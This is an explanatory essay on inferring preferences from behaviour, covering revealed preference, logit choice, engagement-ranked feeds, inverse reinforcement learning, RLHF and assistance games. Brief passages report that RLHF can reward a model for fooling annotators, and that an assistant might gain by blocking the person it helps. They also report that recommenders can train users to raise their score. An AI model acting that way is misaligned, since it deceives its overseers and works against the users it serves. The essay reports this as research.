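# Inferring what people want from what they do, and how social media changes what they want

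## Preferences, choices and recommender systems: the basic concepts

A preference is a ranking of options by how much a person wants them. We can't observe this ranking directly, so we have to infer it, and the most plentiful evidence is what people choose. Economists infer preferences from purchases, AI researchers from demonstrations and comparisons, and online platforms from clicks and viewing time. The inference can go wrong because people make mistakes or act against their considered wishes, and because the system that records their choices may also change what they want.

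A person opens a video app late in the evening and watches twenty short clips in a row. She may have liked them, or she may have picked up the phone out of habit and kept watching because the next clip always started by itself. The fourth clip may have made her angry, and the anger may have kept her watching for the next six. She may have been bored, or the app may have had nothing better to offer. The platform's log contains the same twenty entries in every case, but showing her more clips like these would serve her well if she liked them and probably would not if she watched out of anger or habit.

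### What choices reveal

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson gave a precise form to the idea that choices are good evidence of preferences. Late nineteenth-century economists had explained purchases by the pleasure that goods bring, which they treated as a quantity. *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory* (Hands, 2007) describes how this psychology fell out of favour, largely because feelings could not be observed. Economists then reduced utility to a ranking, in which a higher number meant only that the consumer placed a bundle of goods higher, and any other numbers in the same order would do equally well. Samuelson thought that even this kept too much psychology, and set out to rebuild the theory on observable behaviour alone.

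A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses. If a shopper takes A when she could have had B, she reveals that she likes A at least as well as B. Her choices must be consistent to yield a ranking. Samuelson's consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, requires that if she chooses A when B is available, she does not choose B over A on another occasion.

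Suppose a shopper can buy a basket of three coffees and one tea, or a basket of one coffee and three teas. In the first week a coffee costs $2 and a tea $1, so the coffee basket costs $7 and the tea basket $5. She buys the coffee basket, though she could have afforded the other. In the second week the prices swap, so the tea basket costs $7 and the coffee basket $5, and she buys the tea basket. No fixed preference for one basket over the other can explain both purchases. Indifference can't explain them either if she values the spare $2, because she would then have bought the cheaper basket each week.

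The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* states the theorem that if a person's choices from every set of options obey the axiom, there is a ranking that covers every pair of options, contains no cycles and reproduces all of the choices. Real data never cover every set, and *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) describes how later economists dealt with that. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker extended the axiom to longer chains, so that a person who reveals A over B and B over C may not go on to reveal C over A. In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed that a finite list of prices and purchases satisfies a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's condition exactly when some utility function fits the whole list. A shopper who passes this test behaves as if she were following a ranking, but usually many different rankings would fit the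 same few purchases.

A failed test is also ambiguous, because the coffee drinker may have made a mistake in the second week or her taste may have changed in between. With only a few choices, an observer cannot easily tell a violation of the axiom from a change of taste. The method therefore assumes that preferences stay the same while the observer collects the data, and a feed that adapts to its user every day puts that assumption in doubt.

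There is an older objection, and I think it does more damage to Samuelson's programme than inconsistency does.

*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* argues that choices express preferences only in combination with beliefs about what is on offer. In its example, Romeo believes Juliet is dead, takes poison and dies, although he could still have eloped with her. If choice defines preference, he preferred death to eloping. The same problem often arises on a smaller scale in social media feeds. When a user taps a clip because the title promises a recipe and gets an advertisement, her tap reflects what she expected to see rather than a preference for the advertisement.

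Defining preference by choice also means that a person has no preferences among things they never get to choose between, and most of what exists on a platform never reaches any one user's screen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* adds the economist Amartya Sen's point that people also choose out of tradition, habit and moral commitment, so a choice need not show what would make the chooser better off. Later defenders of revealed preference reply that the theory never denied that such motives exist. Hédoin weighs that reply against Sen's critique and finds that it succeeds in part.

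Many economists use the term in a more modest sense. They infer preferences from market data together with assumptions about what buyers believed. This practice is uncontroversial, but the assumptions must come from a source other than the choices themselves.

### Asking people instead

A stated preference is one a person reports when asked, rather than one inferred from their choices. Questions can cover options that people have not had the chance to choose. Suppose a dealer sells only fast, expensive German cars and slow, cheap American ones. No amount of sales data can show whether buyers pay for the speed or the badge, because the two always come together. An analyst can instead use a questionnaire to describe a slow German car and a fast American one and ask buyers which they would take.

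People's answers about their preferences can also be unreliable. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) note that people may not report their preferences accurately and that the wording of a question can influence the reply. A user might say yes to "Would you like to see fewer upsetting posts?" and no to "Should the app hide news about the war?", though the two settings would remove many of the same posts. Answering is also a kind of behaviour, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that a wish for privacy or status can shape what people say they prefer. People who face many complicated trade-offs may also fall back on a rule of thumb, such as always picking the cheapest phone, which may not reflect how they value a phone's features.

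Platforms mostly rely on users' behaviour rather than their ratings. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) say in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that the industry has widely dropped recommenders that draw on ratings, because they were less effective at predicting what users do. That is a sound reason if the aim is to predict behaviour, but a comparison based on predicting behaviour is not evidence that ratings are a worse guide to what people want.

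### People who choose imperfectly

People who face the same options twice often choose differently, and a strict consistency test treats every such wobble as a failure. Most practical work therefore uses a rule that tolerates error. The logit choice rule gives the probability that a person picks option a:

P(a) = exp(b × u(a)) / [sum of exp(b × u(x)) over all available options x]

Here u(a) is the utility of option a, a number for how much the person wants it, and b measures how consistently she picks what she wants more. At b = 0 she chooses at random. As b grows, she comes closer to always taking the best option. AI researchers use the term noisy rationality for the assumption that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. The economist Daniel McFadden used choice models of this family to predict demand for the Bay Area Rapid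 Transit system before it was built, and he won a Nobel prize in 2000 for his work on them.

With two clips, A and B, the rule gives these results:

| Utility of A | Utility of B | Consistency b | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 98% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 98% |

The calculation is e / (e + 1), or 2.718 / 3.718, in the first row and e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1), or about 54.6 / 55.6, in the other two. A viewer who mildly prefers A and chooses carefully produces the same record as a viewer who strongly prefers A and chooses carelessly. An observer who sees A chosen 98 times in 100 can calculate from the logarithm of 98/2 that b times the difference in utility is about 3.9, but cannot separate the two factors from choices alone, however many are recorded.

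Statistical software gets round this by fixing the amount of noise. Economists often divide the other weights by the weight buyers put on price, which cancels b and gives a willingness to pay in dollars, provided the same b applies to everything in the comparison. A free video feed has no prices, so a platform can learn that two users both pick football over news 98% of the time and still not know which of them would mind losing football.

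The rule also assumes that errors are not systematically biased. If a viewer keeps choosing clips she wishes she would skip, as people with self-control problems do, the rule assigns those clips high utility.

### How a feed ranks by engagement

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user. The result is an algorithmic feed, whereas a chronological feed lists posts from followed accounts in order of time. Franklin and colleagues describe commercial recommenders as designed to encourage behaviour that serves the platform, such as clicks, purchases and time spent. Engagement is the general term for these and other measured reactions, including likes, reposts and replies.

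In outline, the software first gathers candidate clips. A statistical model, fitted to records of past behaviour, then estimates how likely the user is to react to each clip in various ways. If the user has a short history, the model can use data from other users. Collaborative filtering, a common technique for doing this, assumes that people with similar behaviour or backgrounds have similar preferences. The software then combines the estimates into a score for each clip, sorts the clips by score and records what the user does next for use in later predictions.

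The order in which a recommender ranks items depends on how many points it gives each action. Suppose a user has a 60% chance of finishing clip A and a 2% chance of sharing it, while for clip B the chances are 40% and 10%. If a finish counts 1 point and a share 5, A scores 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70 and B scores 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90, so B ranks first. If a share counts only 1 point, A ranks first by 0.62 to 0.50, even though the user's tastes are the same. The score also doesn't distinguish a share out of delight from a share out of outrage, unless someone adds a signal that does.

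AI researchers describe such a system by its reward function and its policy. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how good it is. In a video feed, the situation might be the user's history and the time of day, the action might be showing a particular clip, and the number might be how many seconds she watches it. A policy determines which action to take in each situation, such as which clip to show. The user has a policy too, since she watches some clips and swipes others away, and researchers usually represent her preferences by a reward function of her own. Inferring that function from her behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning.

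The horizon is how many steps ahead the system optimizes. Suppose a viewer shown clip X would watch it for 30 seconds and later clips for 20 seconds each. If shown clip Y, she would watch it for only 10 seconds but get drawn into a series and watch its later clips for 40 seconds each. A myopic system, which optimizes only one step ahead, shows X. Over three steps, X yields 30 + 20 + 20 = 70 seconds and Y yields 10 + 40 + 40 = 90, so a system with that longer horizon shows Y. The total is the same whether Y introduced her to something she is glad to have found or left her with a craving she would rather not have.

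### What can change in a user

Suppose the viewer skipped boxing clips in June but watches them to the end in December. At least four changes in her could explain the difference.

She may have new information. She has always liked to follow people from home, and a woman from her town is now fighting for a title. Her underlying preferences are the same as before, just as someone who learns which lottery ticket will win suddenly wants that ticket without having a new desire for money. Or her attitude may have changed, so that she now admires boxing when she used to think it brutal. An attitude is an evaluation of one thing, not a ranking, so she can admire boxing and still prefer to watch cooking. She may also be watching out of habit, because the app has shown her boxing at the same hour for months and she no longer swipes past it. In that case, a different hour or a different app might end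 the viewing. Finally, her preference may have changed, so that she now ranks boxing above cooking given the same information and would choose it wherever she had the choice.

Franklin and colleagues define preference more broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. This includes attitudes and habits as well as rankings. They have a reason for this breadth, since much of what motivates people is automatic. But their definition counts a change in clicks, a change in warmth towards a political party and a change in what someone wants all as preference change, though evidence for one may not be evidence for another. Ashton and Franklin themselves complain that the term is vague and sometimes covers beliefs and moods.

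Some economists doubt that the fourth kind of change is ever needed to explain behaviour. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes can account even for addiction and fashion. On their account, a heroin user has always wanted euphoria, but past use makes it harder to produce, so he takes more of the drug. A fashionable dresser has always wanted distinction, but the clothes that confer it change. This kind of explanation is hard to refute, because an ingenious theorist can nearly always find some deeper want that stayed fixed. But even if a model with fixed tastes fits the behaviour, the tastes may have changed.

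People also have preferences about which preferences to have, called second-order preferences or meta-preferences. A smoker may prefer not to want cigarettes, and Ashton and Franklin mention a person who enjoys a film and wishes she did not. Second-order preferences affect whether people welcome a change in what they want. Someone who dislikes mushrooms but would love to like them has no complaint against a feed that leads her to like them.

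A platform first has the practical problem of noticing that a shift has happened at all. Ashton and Franklin point out that when a recommender keeps updating on its users' behaviour, it is hard to know whether the system has learned about the users, whether the users have changed, or whether the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. If the boxing clips hold the viewer longer in December than in June, the viewing log is consistent with all three explanations. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as a comparable group of people who spent those months with a different feed.

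## Learning what a person wants from demonstrations and comparisons

The consistency tests that grew out of Samuelson's work check whether some ranking fits a shopper's purchases. A machine acting for someone also has to weigh options the person has never faced, so AI researchers usually want a reward function, which assigns numbers to options. Every method of inferring one relies on an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions.

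### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the person acts optimally. It describes the person's world as a Markov decision process without the rewards, which leaves a set of states, the actions available in them, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. Given the person's policy, the method looks for rewards under which no other action in any state would have been worth more in the long run.

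Suppose a man goes out every evening to either a café or a gym, and always picks the café. The café gives him a reward of x and the gym a reward of y. Tonight's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's options, so his policy is optimal whenever x is at least as large as y. Rewards of 1 and 0 fit his behaviour, as do 1,000 and −1,000, or 0 and 0. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal.

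A partial fix is to require that the observed policy be the only optimal one. As Vaidyanath points out in the review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this excludes a reward of zero everywhere but still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero, such as 0.0001 for the café and 0 for the gym.

Ng and Russell therefore choose among the fits by a margin. They prefer the reward that puts the largest gap between the observed action and the next best one, added up over all states. They cap the size of rewards, since otherwise the gap could grow without limit, and subtract a penalty for large rewards because they regard small ones as simpler. With a cap of 1 and a penalty of λ per unit, the café problem is to maximize

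x − y − λ(|x| + |y|)

The answer is x = 1 and y = −1 if λ is below 1, and zero for both if λ is above 1. Larger problems have a similar jump, and the best penalty is just below the jump.

According to this solution, the man dislikes the gym as much as he likes the café. His evenings show only that he ranks the café at least as high as the gym, and he may like both. The rest comes from the tie-breaking rule, which Ng and Russell themselves call a heuristic. Similar rules are still in use. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) rules out the zero solution by maximizing the gap between the expert and a policy that acts at random.

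In practice, an observer has only a handful of recorded trips or sessions, and there are far too many states to give each its own reward. Ng and Russell therefore write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as minutes of travel and number of turns, and search for the weights. The search starts with one random policy and finds weights that give the person's behaviour a higher total reward than that policy. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set of policies for comparison, and finds new weights that give the person's behaviour a higher total reward than every policy in the set. These steps repeat until the weights are good enough.

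Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the same weighted sums to learn a task from an expert. If two drivers cover the same average number of motorway miles and make the same average number of turns, any weighted sum of those features gives them the same score. A machine that matches an expert's averages therefore does as well as the expert by the expert's own standards, even if its estimate of the weights is wrong. This is enough to copy a skill, but less useful for finding out what the driver would want on unfamiliar roads. The machine also copies the driver's mistakes, so if the driver often gets lost, it will drive as many wasted miles.

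Some researchers estimate a set of possible rewards rather than picking one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) estimates the set of all rewards that could explain an optimal demonstrator, using demonstrators who fall short of the optimum by no more than a stated amount. Demonstrations labelled as bad can help narrow this set, because they rule out rewards that would have made them good.

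### Maximum entropy and a driver's routes

People vary their routes and take wrong turns, and then there may be no reward except zero that makes everything they did optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the demand for optimality with a probability for each whole route:

P(route) = exp(w · f(route)) / Z

Here f(route) lists the route's features, w lists the weight on each feature, and the route's reward is the weighted sum w · f(route). Z is the sum of exp(w · f(route)) over all available routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the logit rule from the previous section with whole routes as the options.

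Ziebart and colleagues derive the formula from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the driver's average feature counts. They choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, because any other would favour some routes without support from the counts. As a description of how people choose, the resulting formula is a model of noisy rationality.

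Suppose three routes to work differ only in their number of left turns, and a driver makes seven trips.

| Route | Left turns | Trips taken | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 57% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 29% |
| C | 2 | 1 | 14% |

The seven trips contain four left turns, an average of 0.57. Fitting starts with a weight of 0 on left turns, which makes the routes equally likely and gives a predicted average of 1. Each correction is the observed average minus the predicted one, so the first is 0.57 − 1 = −0.43. A weight of −0.43 lowers the predicted average to 0.72, which is still too high, so the next correction is −0.15. The weight settles at −0.69, where each additional left turn halves a route's probability. The three routes then have probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the predicted average is 4/7, which matches the observed average.

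The same weight applies in new places. If another trip offers one route with one left turn and another with three, the formula gives an 80% chance that the person takes the first.

However, the fit depends only on the average number of left turns. A driver who took A five times and C twice would also have made four left turns in seven trips, and so would get the same weight and the same probabilities. This driver never uses B, perhaps because of a school or a bad junction missing from the list of features, but the model would still give B a 29% chance.

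It also matters whether the logit rule applies to whole routes or to each junction. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. If the rule applies to whole routes, each has a probability of one third. If it applies at each junction, the driver has a 50% chance of taking the shared road and then chooses between its two branches, so those two routes get 25% each and the separate route gets 50%. Under the junction rule, someone who used all three routes equally would appear to prefer the shared road.

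Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on the GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, and they described each route by 22 features, including road type, speed, lanes and turns. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took. Predicting the fastest route gave 72%, and a maximum-margin method gave 75%.

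Ziebart and colleagues describe the function they learned as the drivers' collective utility function. But their evidence shows only that it helps predict what drivers do, and a habit shared by most of the drivers would improve the predictions as much as a preference would. The approach still spread widely. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls a version adapted to environments with chance events the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

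### Temptation and false beliefs

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir assign a probability to every candidate reward function instead of settling on one. They multiply each candidate's prior probability by the chance that someone with that reward function would have acted as the person did, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. That chance depends on a model of how people choose, which can include more than random error.

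In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modelled people as making systematic errors because of false beliefs and a bias toward immediate rewards. A noisy rationality model, which assumes that errors are random, would treat the results of both as preferences. For example, it would infer that a viewer prefers the clips she keeps choosing, even if she wishes she would skip them.

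They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward's value by 1 + kd, where d is how far off the reward is and k is how steeply the person discounts. Their main example involves a vegetarian café and a chain of donut shops. Suppose Alice is setting out for lunch. One donut shop is three blocks away in one direction. The café is six blocks away in the other direction, and she would pass a second donut shop after four blocks. Suppose also that the café is worth 24 to her, a donut is worth 10, and k is 1 per block.

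| Where Alice is | Nearer donut branch | Donut branch on the way | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/4 = 2.5 | 10/5 = 2.0 | 24/7 = 3.4 |
| At the branch on the way | behind her | 10/1 = 10 | 24/3 = 8 |

Alice heads for the café but goes into the donut shop when she reaches it. Evans and colleagues call such a planner naive, because she doesn't foresee that she will prefer the donut once she is at the door. Beth has the same tastes but foresees the change, so she walks eight blocks along another street to reach the café without passing the shop. From the start, the café by this route is worth 24/9, or about 2.7, which is still more than the nearer donut is worth.

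An observer can use Alice's route to estimate how much she values the café relative to a donut. If she chooses without noise and k is 1, the café must be worth at least 1.75 times as much to her as a donut, or she would have gone to the nearer branch. It must also be worth less than 3 times as much, or she would have walked past the second branch. Her route is therefore evidence that she values the café more, even though she ate a donut. Under a model with only random error, walking away from the nearer branch would count as a mistake.

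The observer doesn't know k or whether Alice is naive, and Alice may not have known that the nearer branch was open. The algorithm therefore assigns probabilities to combinations of values, beliefs, planning style, discount rate and noise. In one test, it was given three lunch choices by the same imaginary agent, who went to the donut shop twice and took the long way round to the café once. It gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. When the model left out time inconsistency, the algorithm inferred from the same choices that the agent preferred the donut shop.

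Evans and colleagues then showed the three lunches to 50 people, and 54% thought the agent preferred the café. They take this as support for the model, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split. Their other experiments are more convincing on a narrower point. When 120 people knew that the agent usually went to the café and had accurate beliefs, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the odd routes. Without that background, people writing their own explanations mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model also ranked these explanations higher.

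Alice was not a real person, so the experiments compare an algorithm's guesses about what she wants with other people's guesses. Evans and colleagues list a better standard among their priorities for future work. The 59% also depends on the prior, and rises when the model initially treats very noisy behaviour as less likely.

### Comparisons and human feedback

Judging two attempts at a task is often easier than demonstrating it. Someone who couldn't write a good summary of a legal contract may still be able to tell which of two summaries is better. Learning from pairwise comparisons uses such judgements, and assumes that people make them by the logit rule with the consistency b fixed at 1. Statisticians call this two-option case the Bradley–Terry model.

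Suppose people prefer summary A to summary B in 75 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in another 75 of 100. Odds of three to one mean that the rewards in each pair differ by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The gap between A and C is then about 2.2, so the rule predicts that people will choose A over C nine times in ten. The predictions depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 50 to all three rewards would not change them.

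Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies this to language models. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a paid annotator picks the better one. After many such choices, engineers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the annotators' choices are as likely as possible under this rule. The reward model can then score millions of answers that no annotator has read, and engineers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

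Comparisons can also narrow down the weights in a simpler reward function. Suppose a commuter prefers a 12-minute route without left turns to a 10-minute route with three of them. Avoiding each turn must then be worth more than 40 seconds to her. If she also prefers that 10-minute route to a 14-minute one without left turns, avoiding each turn must be worth less than 80 seconds. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses this procedure with many features at once, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights. A careless answer can permanently rule out the true weights, whereas under the logit rule it would only make them look less likely.

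Asking annotators for judgements avoids some of the trouble with clicks, since an annotator can say that an answer is infuriating and bad. But annotators judge how an answer looks, usually long before anyone has acted on it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that annotators can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, so training rewards a model for fooling them. Laidlaw and colleagues add that rating one reply at a time discourages clarifying questions, because a question seldom looks as helpful as an answer. The annotator's preferences may also differ from those of the user who later types the request.

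Developers still use demonstrations alongside comparisons, commonly training language models to imitate answers written by people before applying RLHF. Imitation is weaker on long tasks because a small error takes the machine into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where it makes more errors. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a finding that the loss from these errors can grow with the square of the task's length, and recommends learning a reward from the demonstrations as a remedy.

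Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, do this with a short list of features that describe an answer. They train a small classifier to separate the experts' answers from the model's own and use its output as the reward. They report improvements both for models that had already learned by imitation and for models that had not. The classifier rewards whichever listed features separate the two sets of answers, so if length is on the list and the experts happened to write shorter answers, shorter answers will get a higher reward whether or not anyone wanted them.

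### When the person is also teaching

All of these methods treat the person as a source of data. But someone showing a new colleague how to use the coffee machine adapts her actions to teach him. She slows down, exaggerates the important step, and undoes his mistake while he is watching. Assistance games include this kind of behaviour. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced them in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, two years after Alan Fern and colleagues published a similar idea.

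The game has two players, a person and a machine, who receive the same reward. That reward depends on θ, which represents what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the machine starts with probabilities over its possible values and updates them as it watches the person act. The machine chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, given what it has learned and what it could still learn. Asking a question or pausing can therefore be worthwhile even if it lowers the immediate reward. Fooling the person does not increase the machine's reward, because the reward depends on θ and not on the person's approval.

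*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) uses toy blocks to show what difference teaching makes. Two blocks are already stacked. The person wants either an L, which needs one more block on top and one at the side, or a squat shape, which needs two at the side. She places one block and the robot places the last.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 80% for the L and interprets her moves by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, as if she were working alone. She wants the squat shape and puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the squat shape would certainly do that, and someone who wanted the L would do it half the time, since the order of the two blocks makes no difference to her. The probability of the squat shape rises to

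(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The L is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had started with the top block, the robot would have added one at the side and also built an L. She has no move that gets her what she wants, however rational the robot assumes her to be.

A person who understands how the robot interprets her moves would use the top block to ask for an L, because that leaves no doubt. A block at the side then signals the squat shape. A robot designed to expect such signals can identify the shape with certainty after a single move, and signalling takes the person no extra effort. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning is enough in any game where each goal has its own signal and no signal wastes effort.

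The gain depends on people choosing their actions to teach the robot. If the odds are still 80% and 20% but people place blocks without thinking about the robot, the ordinary robot always builds an L, so it fails the 20% who want the squat shape. The robot designed to expect signals gets those cases right, but it builds the wrong shape for anyone who wants an L and happens to start at the side, which is half of the 80%, or 40% of all cases. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge earlier doubts of this kind and answer that a robot that responds more strongly to people's actions leaves them more control over the outcome. They tested the method only in simulation, so they do not show whether people would learn to use the signals.

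### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. The assistant gains a point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block and loses a point for each mistake.

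A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. It learned to build almost nothing, because an assistant that doesn't yet know the plan usually places the wrong block. Laidlaw and colleagues tried counting only the assistant's own blocks toward its reward, which helped a little, but they warn that such an assistant might gain by stopping the person from building. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts what the finished house looks like and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses both predictions to compare possible moves.

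Training an assistant requires a simulated person for it to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight and compared them with recordings of five people building. Two of the simulated builders chose actions to maximize reward, one of them by approximating noisy rationality. These two had finished about 80% of a house after three minutes, compared with 25% for real people, and were by far the worst at predicting what real people would do next. Assistants trained with them were also the worst. The best assistants were trained with simulated builders that combined imitation of the recordings with some planning. Noisy rationality described people's actions poorly even in a game with an explicit goal and no temptations.

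Sixteen participants then built the same house five times each. After a practice round, they worked alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an experienced human player, in varying order. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several remarked that AssistanceZero learned from corrections, removing similar misplaced blocks after a participant broke one.

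The study is small, but it involved real people and found a large gap between the two machines. It doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF, since Laidlaw and colleagues found no sensible way to apply full RLHF to the building task. The participants also had an exact blueprint, whereas people who ask a chatbot for help with a cover letter often don't know exactly what they want.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models, where the main decision is whether to ask a question or get on with the task. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that "make lunch" means a vegetarian lunch. The right meal is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so acting at once is worth 0.7 on average. If asking a question subtracts 0.1, asking first is worth 0.9, and the assistant should ask. But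 if the user can exchange a wrong meal for the right one, and doing so also subtracts 0.1, acting first is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, and the assistant should act without asking.

REVOIR uses a language model to decide whether to ask the user a question. It writes down several guesses about what the user wants, weights them by how well they fit the conversation, and simulates the user's reply to a possible question under each guess. It asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On a test of household planning with hidden user preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences. A model specially trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about 6 percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions the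 more they reasoned.

The users in these tests were language models too. As a precaution, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave REVOIR a different model of the user from the one that ran the test, but simulated users have quirks that people lack. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the simulated user answered any vague question, such as whether there was anything else to add, by revealing the next piece of the hidden goal. The assistant being trained soon asked little else, so the researchers had to make the simulated user stricter. Real users might well answer "no" to such questions, so REVOIR's figures are better evidence about its reasoning than about how satisfied people would be with it.

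*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a philosophical objection to the whole approach. It argues that an assistance game allows for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but always assumes they have one. The paper draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values have no common measure. A woman torn between caring for her father and taking a job abroad may have no hidden number for either, and a machine that treats her hesitation as noise around such a number would misunderstand her. The objection has little force when an assistant is helping to build a Minecraft house from a blueprint, but much more when it is helping someone decide how to live.

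Theorists have begun to work out how well any assistant could do. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give learning procedures for a person and an assistant who play repeatedly. In the long run, the pair get at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have achieved. They also prove that no efficient procedure can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The guarantee requires the person to follow a prescribed procedure too, which real users won't do.

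Their guarantee allows the person's preferences to differ from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before the first round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist well if preferences can respond to what the assistant does. This harder case applies to a recommender whose clips change what its user wants next week.

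## The proof that behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

All of these methods depend on an assumption about how people turn wants into actions, and that assumption may be wrong. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017; published at NeurIPS in 2018) proved that behaviour alone is not enough to infer both people's wants and their mistakes. The basic result has a one-line proof. More surprisingly, they also found that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem.

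### Any reward fits any behaviour

Suppose a woman eats a bar of chocolate every evening. She probably likes chocolate and chooses accordingly. But she might hate chocolate and always choose the option she likes least. Or she might want nothing at all and eat by rote.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which takes values from −1 to 1, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. If R is what she wants, then p(R) is what she does. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π, and decomposing the policy means finding a compatible pair.

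| Explanation | Reward for eating | Reward for skipping | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants chocolate and plans well | 1 | −1 | Takes the highest reward |
| She hates chocolate and plans perversely | −1 | 1 | Takes the lowest reward |
| She wants nothing and acts by rote | 0 | 0 | Eats, whatever the rewards |

All three pairs predict that she eats the chocolate. The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for any R. This planner describes someone who eats chocolate by rote, who could love it, hate it or not care about it.

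Watching her for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that have never come up. Suppose the shop doubles its price and she stops buying. She may like chocolate but now mind the cost more than she enjoys the bar. Or she may hate chocolate, enjoy spending money and always take the worst option, in which case she would stop buying at exactly the same price.

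This ambiguity is worse than the one in the café and gym example, where many rewards made the man's evenings optimal. An observer who knew that he always acted optimally could remove most of that ambiguity by watching him in enough different environments. Without that knowledge, each new environment only adds behaviour that the wrong planners can fit too. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that a description of what is cannot establish what ought to be without a further premise.

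### The cost of not knowing

Suppose a household robot has to decide whether to keep the woman's cupboard stocked with chocolate. If she likes chocolate, a full cupboard is worth 1 and an empty one −1, and if she hates it, the values are reversed. A policy's regret is the best possible reward minus the reward the policy earns. Stocking the cupboard for someone who hates chocolate has a regret of 2, and so does leaving it empty for someone who likes it. Tossing a coin earns 0 on average, so its expected regret is 1 in both cases, and no policy can guarantee a lower one.

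Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy the robot follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst regret any policy could have.

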